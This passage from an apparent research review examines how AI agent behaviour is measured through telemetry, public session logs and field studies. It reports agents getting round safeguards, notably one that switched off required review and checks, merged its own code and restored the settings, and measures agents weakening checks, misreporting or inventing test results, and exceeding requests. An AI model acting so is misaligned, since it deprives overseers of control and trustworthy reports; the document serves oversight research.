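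The median turn lasted 63 seconds, which is close to the 45 seconds for Claude Code given the differences in product, users and date. Tool failures occurred in about 9% of turns. Turns with repeated failures typically involved 36 model calls because the agent kept trying to recover. Sessions with more than one turn consisted mostly of waiting, with the user idle for a median of 80% of the time. An hour-long session may therefore contain only a few minutes of work by the agent, so session length is a much worse measure of autonomy than turn length.

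Liu and colleagues also report that agents started 87% of model calls and users 13%. This follows almost directly from their definitions. Each turn begins with exactly one user-started call, and the data contain 95.1 million turns and 760.5 million calls, so users started about one call in eight. These shares don't measure supervision, because a user could give one instruction and approve every tool call that followed, and the agent would still have started most of the model calls. They are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that people are involved in 87% of tool calls on simple tasks.

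OpenAI's study used automated classifiers so that researchers wouldn't read messages, and it published only aggregates. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. To see whether the growth came from programmers, they had a model assign each user to a group based on recent requests, and tested the method on a small sample of OpenAI employees. The model classed over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. The test is weaker evidence that the method works for the public, because OpenAI's employees use Codex much more than other people do, and the model has fewer requests to judge from when a user is only occasional.

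The studies also differ in what they count as using an agent, so auditors cannot directly compare their percentages. In the week before 11 June 2026, only 60.3% of Codex turns involved an outside tool, and some of the rest were ordinary conversation. In the Copilot data, a fifth of turns were a single model call without tools. Anthropic's API sample contains only tool calls, and the Comet study used its own strict definition.

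| Study | Period | Main units | Did a model read the content? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | Yes | Review outside the API, other providers' models |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Turns and sessions | For some findings | Non-interactive runs, other products |
| Yang and colleagues | July to October 2025 | Users and queries | Yes, in reworded form | Enterprise and government users, people who opted out |
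| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | Tokens | For about 0.25% of prompts | Traffic outside OpenRouter |
| Liu and colleagues | First week of June 2026 | Model calls, turns and sessions | No | Traffic outside US regions |
| Johnston and colleagues | Up to June 2026 | Users and output tokens | Yes | Other companies' agents |

### The company chooses the questions

Companies decide what to measure, and they may avoid questions with embarrassing answers. The test of browser agents by Ukani and colleagues raised an obvious question for Perplexity: how often does Comet give a user's details to a website that the user never mentioned? Yang and colleagues studied who used Comet and for what, but they did not study how often this happens. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, for example by deleting remote branches of a code project,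 but the main findings of its February study do not include a rate for such incidents.

The companies that hold usage data also draw policy conclusions from it. Anthropic argues from its data that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. This may be right, but Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if lawmakers agreed. Experienced users in its data approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more, but the data don't show whether their interruptions prevented as much harm as approvals would have. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

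Outsiders can't rerun any of these analyses, so even simple discrepancies are hard to resolve. The Copilot study's abstract gives a total of 95 trillion tokens, but its description of the dataset gives about 45 trillion. The study also puts the median number of model calls per turn at three in one passage and 4.5 in a table. There may be a good explanation, such as a different way of counting, but only someone with the data could confirm it. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) points out that the Microsoft researchers released none of their logs.

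The companies have good reasons for withholding raw data. A coding session can contain a firm's unpublished source code and passwords, and one of Anthropic's clusters consists of agents that retrieve patients' medical records. Deleting names would not make the data anonymous, because the content of a conversation or program often identifies its author. A company that published transcripts to support a reported percentage would harm the people an audit is supposed to protect, and many customers would probably stop allowing any analysis.

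Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding information about the method. A company can publish its classifier's error rates, the number of deployments behind a share of calls, and results for questions that outsiders propose without revealing any conversations. Anthropic has disclosed part of its method by publishing the full instructions it gave Claude for classifying tool calls. Other researchers can apply these instructions to logs that developers have made public, where it is known whether a person was supervising, and count the mistakes. The error rate on private traffic might differ, since public projects are not typical of all the work people give to agents.

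Outsiders can also compare some findings with data from another source. Operators can export Claude Code's telemetry, and an analytics vendor, jellyfishresearch, used such exports to assemble its own dataset. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most runs are short and a few are very long. But these figures are for sessions, not turns, so they can't confirm the 45-minute figure, and Anthropic's software produced the telemetry in both cases.

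## Session logs that outside researchers can read

Some developers' coding sessions are public, and anyone can read them step by step. These logs can contain prompts and code, which the Copilot data that Liu and colleagues analysed did not include. Other researchers can therefore check a finding by reading the same session, or recount using their own definitions.

### What a log adds to a result

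A coding agent often delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. The pull request contains the changed lines, a description and any discussion. As Richards and colleagues point out, the pull request doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran, whether it ran the tests, or what it did if they failed. If the agent gave up early, there may be no pull request.

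*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a paper from Transluce, a research group that builds software for reading agent logs, describes an agent that merged code without the required review. The project required an approving review and a passing automated check before anyone could merge new code. The agent opened a pull request and, once the checks had passed, told the user that it was merging. It then switched off both requirements, merged its own unreviewed code and switched them back on, which left the project's settings looking as they had before. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. Someone reading the pull request might have noticed that nobody had reviewed it, but would have needed the log to find out how the agent got round the rule.

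Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores need to be supplemented with analysis of the agents' logs. An agent that fails a task because of a syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. The score also doesn't show whether an agent that fixed a bug understood it or copied the fix from the project's history.

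They tested the argument on a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. By reading the logs of 13 models, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. However, they started with tasks that almost every model failed, so they may have missed flaws that helped models pass. The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a simulated customer pressed for something the airline's policy didn't allow. Logs are even more important for agents in everyday use, which often have no score.

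### How researchers obtained the records

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests made by five coding agents up to 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, from more popular projects, it also includes reviews, comments and changed lines. It has no session logs. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the agents' pull requests were identified by bot accounts, labels and data attached to the code. The dataset therefore omits work that a programmer produces with an agent on a laptop and submits without any such mark.

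In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) used the logs that Claude Code and Codex save on users' own machines. They gathered 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, mostly from their own research work, and removed all messages, commands and outputs before release. The remaining counts and times are still useful to engineers. For example, the 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. The project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, also shows how often each tool returned an error. As with the Copilot telemetry, an auditor could learn that a command failed but not what it was for.

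*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects session transcripts from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source program that saves each transcript alongside the code it produced and records which lines the agent wrote. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories (online project folders), though about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Entire doesn't publish the log if a developer throws away everything the agent did. A model judge gave the published sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The share of sessions missing because they were abandoned is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

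AgentLogs, the dataset by Richards and colleagues, includes failed and abandoned sessions because GitHub publishes the logs whether or not the developer keeps the work.

| Dataset | How the records became available | Size | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev | Pull requests marked as an agent's work | 932,791 pull requests | All session logs, unmarked work |
| TraceLab | 43 developers shared their own logs | 4,265 sessions | Prompts, commands, outputs |
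| SWE-chat | Developers installed a logger | Almost 18,000 sessions | Sessions whose output the developer discarded |
| AgentLogs | GitHub displays the logs publicly | 635,886 sessions | Private projects, agents run on users' machines |

How the data is collected affects even simple counts. Claude Code produced 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's smaller set (1.4%), but about 69% of the sessions in SWE-chat. Part of the gap arises because SWE-chat covers a later period, 2026. But Entire also supported Claude Code before any other agent, and AIDev can count only work marked as an agent's, so neither figure measures Claude Code's market share.

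### AgentLogs in detail

GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers, each session in a fresh sandbox. A developer can start an agent by assigning it a reported bug, mentioning it in a comment or typing a prompt. In public repositories, a page called the Agents tab shows every task and log to any visitor. Richards and colleagues took a list of nearly two million public repositories with at least ten stars and downloaded the contents of these pages. Of the repositories still available, 40,565 (2.18%) had used the agents.

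The dataset runs from May 2025 to September 2026 and contains 28,487,431 tool calls. About 40% are file operations such as viewing and editing, and 37% are shell commands, which control a computer through text. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Richards and colleagues report an average of 45.6 tool calls per session, counting only sessions with a non-empty log, which implies that roughly 11,000 sessions have no log entries.

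AgentLogs counts each execution of the agent as a session, so a developer's request for a correction starts a second session within the same task. SWE-chat counts the whole conversation as one session, so its 18,000 sessions are comparable to AgentLogs' 363,624 tasks, not its 635,886 sessions.

The dataset is poorly suited to comparing agents because GitHub's own Copilot cloud agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. Copilot can use models from several companies, but 25.3% of sessions have no model recorded. Claude models ran in between 56.4% and 81.7% of all sessions, depending on how many of the unrecorded sessions used one.

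Trends in session counts are also easy to misread. From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, a type that is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded ordinary reviews as agent sessions. Without these requests, activity peaked at about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September. OpenAI's data showed rapid growth in the use of Codex during the first half of the year, so programmers may have moved to other products rather than given up on agents.

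### How developers and agents work together in SWE-chat

In 41.1% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. In 25.0%, the developer wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. Overall, 59.4% of the code that agents produced remained in the saved version. That share was 44.3% in the April 2026 release, which had 205 repositories, so anyone quoting it should name the release.

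These logs also allow a partial check on Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues found that the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and that one turn in 1,000 exceeded 55 minutes. Anthropic had reported about 45 seconds and more than 45 minutes. In both sources, most turns are short and a few are very long. The sources differ on supervision. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's data, and users interrupted it in 4.5%. The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also count questions differently. Outsiders can examine the turns to see what was counted in SWE-chat, but not in Anthropic's data.

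Users also objected to the agent's work after 45.7% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that it had failed. This figure is less certain than the others because a small language model was used to classify messages as objections. Its labels matched human labels 79% of the time. A larger model reached 83% but would have cost too much to run on every message.

Code written almost entirely by agents triggered 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines from Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, compared with 0.12 for code written by people. This difference is easy to overstate. A third of all the warnings came from one rule, which flags references to a build tool by a label that could later point to different code. A warning is also not a confirmed vulnerability, and developers may give agents different work than they do themselves.

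### Reading half a million sessions

At ten minutes per session, one person would need about 59 working years to read AgentLogs, so researchers combine several methods. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) compares these methods by cost and coverage and describes a security company's own system.

Text search takes the fewest resources. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often agents skip the automatic checks that run before code is saved. Agents can skip them by adding "--no-verify" to the save command, and searching 28 million tool calls for that string would take almost no resources. The search would miss agents that disabled the checks another way, and it would include cases where the user had asked for them to be skipped.

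Clustering can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to search for. Software converts each step or prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers, and then groups similar texts into clusters. But rare behaviour may not form a cluster. When Baumann and colleagues clustered the prompts in SWE-chat, they set a minimum of 520 prompts per cluster, and 52.4% of the prompts were left out of every cluster.

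A model judge answers a question about a session by applying a written rubric. This is the most expensive method, but it can account for meaning, such as whether "go ahead" referred to skipping a check. Transluce drafted its rubrics with one model, tried them on 100 random sessions and rewrote them after reading the cases marked severe. It then used a second model to generate arguments against each severe verdict and then decide whether to uphold it, and people reviewed the disagreements.

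Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people also label some sessions that were not used to write the rubric, to measure the judge's errors. Which errors matter depends on the question. An auditor looking for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, because a person can check the few sessions the judge flags, but a missed case may never be found. To estimate how common a behaviour is, the auditor has to control both kinds of error.

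One objection is that a model judge brings back the unreliability that log analysis was supposed to remove. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but one pass by a model isn't enough. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model extract 29,896 apparent failures from real sessions. A second pass by the same model found adequate evidence for only 16,118 of them. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

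A judge can't make up for missing context. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. In AgentLogs, for example, the session record often leaves out a project's standing instructions and the comment thread that led to the session. This context often appears in the log instead, as a prompt or a tool call, but Richards and colleagues warn that it may be hard to extract reliably. If the instructions barred the agent from changing the main branch, a judge that hadn't seen them could mistake a violation for normal work.

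### Counting failures and oversteps

Tang and colleagues applied their method to 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, and the rest came from transcripts that developers had placed in public repositories using another tool, SpecStory. They counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. One episode could have several labels.

| Type of failure | Share of the 16,118 episodes |
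|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% |

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all sessions, so the first row means that agents broke instructions in 38% of the failures. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. The count of eleven is approximate because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

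Relying on complaints misses failures the developer didn't notice. Developers complained of 0.132 failures per user message with agents in code editors, compared with 0.051 with agents run from the command line, which often work more independently. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, or fewer people may have been watching them. When command-line agents did cause damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors.

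Transluce searched nearly 5,000 SWE-chat sessions for two behaviours, whether or not there was a complaint. Its judge found that the agent weakened a check on its work without permission in 14.7% of sessions and gave the user a falsely favourable account of that work in 34.7%. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% and 1.8% of sessions, respectively. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, for example inventing test results.

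In more than 3,600 sessions from Transluce's own work, the severe rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The agents may have behaved better there, but many sessions contain no check that an agent could weaken. One SWE-chat user, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules, accounted for almost half the severe cases of weakened checks. The 1.9% rate therefore describes this collection of sessions and would poorly predict the rate at another company.

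Definitions of overstepping also vary. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a judge to score how far an agent exceeded its authority, separately from how serious the effects were. An unauthorised action counts as overstepping even if the agent carried it out well. Under Tang and colleagues' method, the same action would count only if the developer objected.

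### What 1,000 clean sessions prove

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions from AgentLogs and finds no violation of some rule. If a share *p* of all sessions contained one, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1,000. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Among 635,886 sessions, that still allows about 1,900 violations.

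This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If a reader or model judge catches only 80% of them, there could be up to about 2,400 violations. Even a perfect reader would have to read about 165,000 sessions, more than a quarter of the total, and find no violations to show that the whole dataset had fewer than ten.

The most harmful events can be so rare that a random sample of sessions misses them. Tang and colleagues found eleven hard-to-reverse cases in 20,574 sessions. If each occurred in a different session, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would miss all eleven about 58% of the time.

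An auditor looking for rare harm should search every session for likely signs of it, such as commands that delete data, and read the matches. One confirmed case is enough to disprove a claim that agents never cause that harm. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can also read a random sample of the remaining sessions, but the sample may miss harm that is rare.

### Consent and privacy

The developers in SWE-chat chose to install a logger and publish its records. Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, email addresses and passwords from the conversations, and included only projects whose licences allow redistribution. A transcript may still mention a colleague or customer who did not agree to be included.

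The people in AgentLogs did not volunteer for research. Richards and colleagues note that GitHub's policies allow anyone to collect public data, but this does not mean the developers consented. Someone who typed a prompt on a public page may have known that strangers could read it, but not expected a research dataset to keep a permanent copy. The dataset also lists 857,428 accounts, far more than it has tasks, because it includes people and bots connected with the pull requests in other ways. For each account, the researchers kept only the login name, an identifier and the creation date. They describe no similar clean-up of the prompts and tool results, where secrets are more likely to appear. If an owner later makes a project private, copies already downloaded will remain.

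Findings about agents can also implicate people. Transluce published a chart of severe cases by account name, although the agents, not the account holders, had misbehaved. The totals would have been just as informative with pseudonyms.

Removing all the text, as Zhu and colleagues did, protects people far better but makes it impossible to judge whether an agent obeyed an instruction. Tang and colleagues took a middle course, releasing their labels for every episode and quotations only from projects with permissive licences, without redistributing the raw transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redacting logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access, which would also suit logs that companies can't make public.

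### A narrow part of agent use

All four datasets cover coding agents, and three cover only public projects. Inside a company, an agent may work on old, undocumented code or hold passwords to live systems. The agents in AgentLogs also work in temporary sandboxes on GitHub's servers, where they have fewer opportunities to do damage than on a programmer's own machine. A low rate of serious harm in AgentLogs would therefore be weak evidence of how much harm Claude Code does on a laptop. It would be even weaker evidence for an agent that answers a firm's email, where the typical violation is sending a message to the wrong person, which can't be undone.

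## Field studies of agents at work

Field studies can provide information missing from an agent's session log, which ends when the agent stops. The log may show that a coding agent submitted a change, but not why the employer wanted it, whether a colleague read it before approving it, or whether anyone used the result.

Field studies can even reveal effects on work the agent took no part in, which would not appear in a log of its actions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer-service workers at Alibaba who began supervising an agent that handled some of their routine chats. Customers then gave slightly higher ratings to the chats these workers still handled themselves, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare.

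### Surveys and interviews

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. The main survey findings cover only the 86 respondents who described an agent in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many findings rest on fewer answers.

Most of the agents do short, supervised tasks. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need, and then identifies risks. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Kochenderfer,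 2026) likewise describes healthcare agents as working under near-total human oversight.

In the interviews, teams said they limited their agents on purpose because they could not otherwise make them reliable enough. Some kept using old models because a new one would break the prompts and checks they had built around the old one. An auditor with only the logs might mistake a ten-step limit set by the developers for the limit of the agent's ability.

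The percentages don't describe agents in general. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey at a summit and an online course run by the University of California, Berkeley, at a developers' meetup and on social media. They were looking for successful deployments, so they would have heard little about agents that companies had abandoned. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. Even if the 31 people who answered the question about checking had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

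People who build agents also know more about how the agents are designed than how they are used. A developer may know that an agent pauses after ten steps, but not whether the employee supervising it reads anything before clicking to continue. In newer studies, researchers therefore question the people who supervise the agents.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. An auditor who counted only approvals and interruptions would miss much of this oversight. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent attempt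 some real software tasks in 2025, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy can therefore limit interview studies as well as requests for logs.

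Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond when an agent asks for permission. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure, and many were unsure what the agent did out of sight. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, which may explain the high approval rate in Anthropic's usage data. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

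### A company that doubled its pull requests

Workplace records can show what people did without relying on their memory. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of code changes and AI use, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared the data but took no part in the analysis.

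The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company in that time, so to isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI both groups would have followed the same trend. The estimated effect was a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached by April 2026.

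The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The average effect of adoption was only about 14% and 18% under two other estimators, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

A public target also gives people a reason to game it, for example by splitting one change into several. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence against this kind of splitting. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

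The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes did not rise, but the number did. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The revert share also offers limited reassurance because a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and people were reviewing less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

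These may be the most useful figures in the study for an auditor, who could use the company's records to disprove a claim that a person reviews every change to its code. The agents' session logs alone would not show whether a person had reviewed a change, because the review happens in another system after the agent has finished.

### From lines of code to software in use

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used public activity and Microsoft's data on its Copilot tools to follow more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison, because many who showed no public sign of using AI were probably using it privately.

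The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

| Outcome | Level after adoption, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing a change or deciding to publish a new version. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on reviewers doubled, which fits this explanation.

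Part of the difference may come from how the figures were calculated. The release figure covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. Among adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent, it covers 7,335 people, compared with 57,377 for commits. The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who had done little before. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 13% more. In the study, agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter.

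Some of the increase may also be due to people adopting new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. Demirer and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit on the bias, since Docker itself may have led to some of the extra commits.

The study also examined four app marketplaces, in addition to releases. The number of new apps had increased in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The study does not directly measure software quality or cover software that companies make for internal use.

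A vendor's claim that its agent "doubles productivity" could therefore be true of pull requests but not of releases. The vendor should name the outcome before anyone examines the data. The best outcome to measure depends on the question. An investor may care most about releases, but someone auditing human oversight should count pull requests, because someone has to read each one whether or not the product ships.

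The two studies also differ on why the gains grew. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but they could not separate the effect of practice from that of improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the models mattered more than practice, because the gains of Claude Code's earliest adopters jumped after Anthropic released a better model.

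### METR's trials and the gap in perception

In both of these studies, developers decided for themselves whether to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a randomised trial, run for METR in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

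Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task. They still misjudged the comparison, which is understandable because nobody who does a task with AI sees how long it would have taken without it.

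The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues cautioned that later models might well speed up the same people. But the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is still a reason to doubt surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI may quickly produce something that would otherwise have taken days but isn't important, such as an interactive dashboard.

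METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the ten developers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero change.

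METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was barred. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Even in the first trial, one participant had withheld tasks that seemed too daunting without AI, according to the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

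Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all tasks are equally long. If the developer submits only the first half, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, although the true average is 35%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, among other changes.

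### Customer service and job interviews

A company that decides which workers get an agent can avoid some of METR's recruitment problems. In August 2024, Alibaba gave an agent to 302 randomly chosen customer-service workers on its Taobao marketplace, while 345 others worked as before. The agent answered routine chats, and the workers could watch and take over. An algorithm also alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, analysed 680,676 chats from that month.

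Routine chats became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of the other chats, which people still handled alone, rose by 0.09 points. Because routine chats were a small share of the total, the average rating across all chats did not change significantly, so reporting only that average would have hidden both effects. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the ratings may not represent everyone.

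The agent handled 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without human help. Those chats were about 65% shorter than similar chats handled by people and did not lead to more repeat contacts, but customers rated them 0.86 points lower. They would have looked successful in a log that recorded only their length and whether a person took over.

The results of human intervention varied with the reason for it. When the algorithm handed a chat to a worker because of a technical problem, ratings were about the same as for chats handled by people throughout. When it did so because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower, and workers wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because Alibaba randomised workers, not the reasons for handing over a chat. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one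 from the other group, but the customer in the matching chat may have been calmer from the start.

Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI voice agents that interview job applicants. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer-service postings in the Philippines. After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. A human recruiter made every hiring decision.

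Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by humans, and those hired were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the direct comparison covered 53,660 applications, and that 18% more applicants started work and 18% more stayed for at least a month. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. It also reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the results of AI interviews, extra work that the interviewing agent's own log would not show.

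### Cause, reach and rare harm

| Design | Showing cause | Generalising beyond one site | Detecting rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Weak, because people misjudge what would have happened without AI | Can reach many organisations, but the people who answer are rarely typical | Can uncover incidents missing from the logs, but not how common they are |
| One company's records | Moderate, because workers choose when to use AI | Weak | Finds only harm that leaves a trace, such as a revert |
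| Public activity of many developers | Moderate, for the same reason | Broad, but only for public projects | Poor unless researchers look for a specific harm |
| Randomised trials | Strong if people follow their assignment | Usually weak, because most cover one employer or a small group | Poor unless the trial is very large |

Results from a randomised experiment may not apply elsewhere. Alibaba's experiment is good evidence about an agent from 2024 that handled under a tenth of one platform's chats, but weak evidence about a bank's agent in 2026. Results can even differ within one company. At the software firm, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but the estimated increase in older projects was only 12% and not statistically significant. He et al. regard the firm as an unusually favourable site because it set no limits on spending for AI tools.

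Rare harms are hard to detect with any study design. Suppose an agent discloses a customer's address to a stranger in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance of at least one case among the 11,069 chats handled by Alibaba's agent would be about 67%. In METR's first trial, where developers could use AI on roughly half of 246 tasks, it would be about 1%. Even if a disclosure occurred at Alibaba, the study might miss it, because its main outcomes were chat length, customer rating and repeat contacts. The customer in the chat might still give five stars, since the address belonged to someone else, who might never learn of the disclosure.

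In its 2026 survey, METR asked about times when an AI had taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence, but it did not analyse the answers in its report. Too few of the people invited took part for the answers to establish a rate, but an investigator could use a single detailed account to decide which logs to request.

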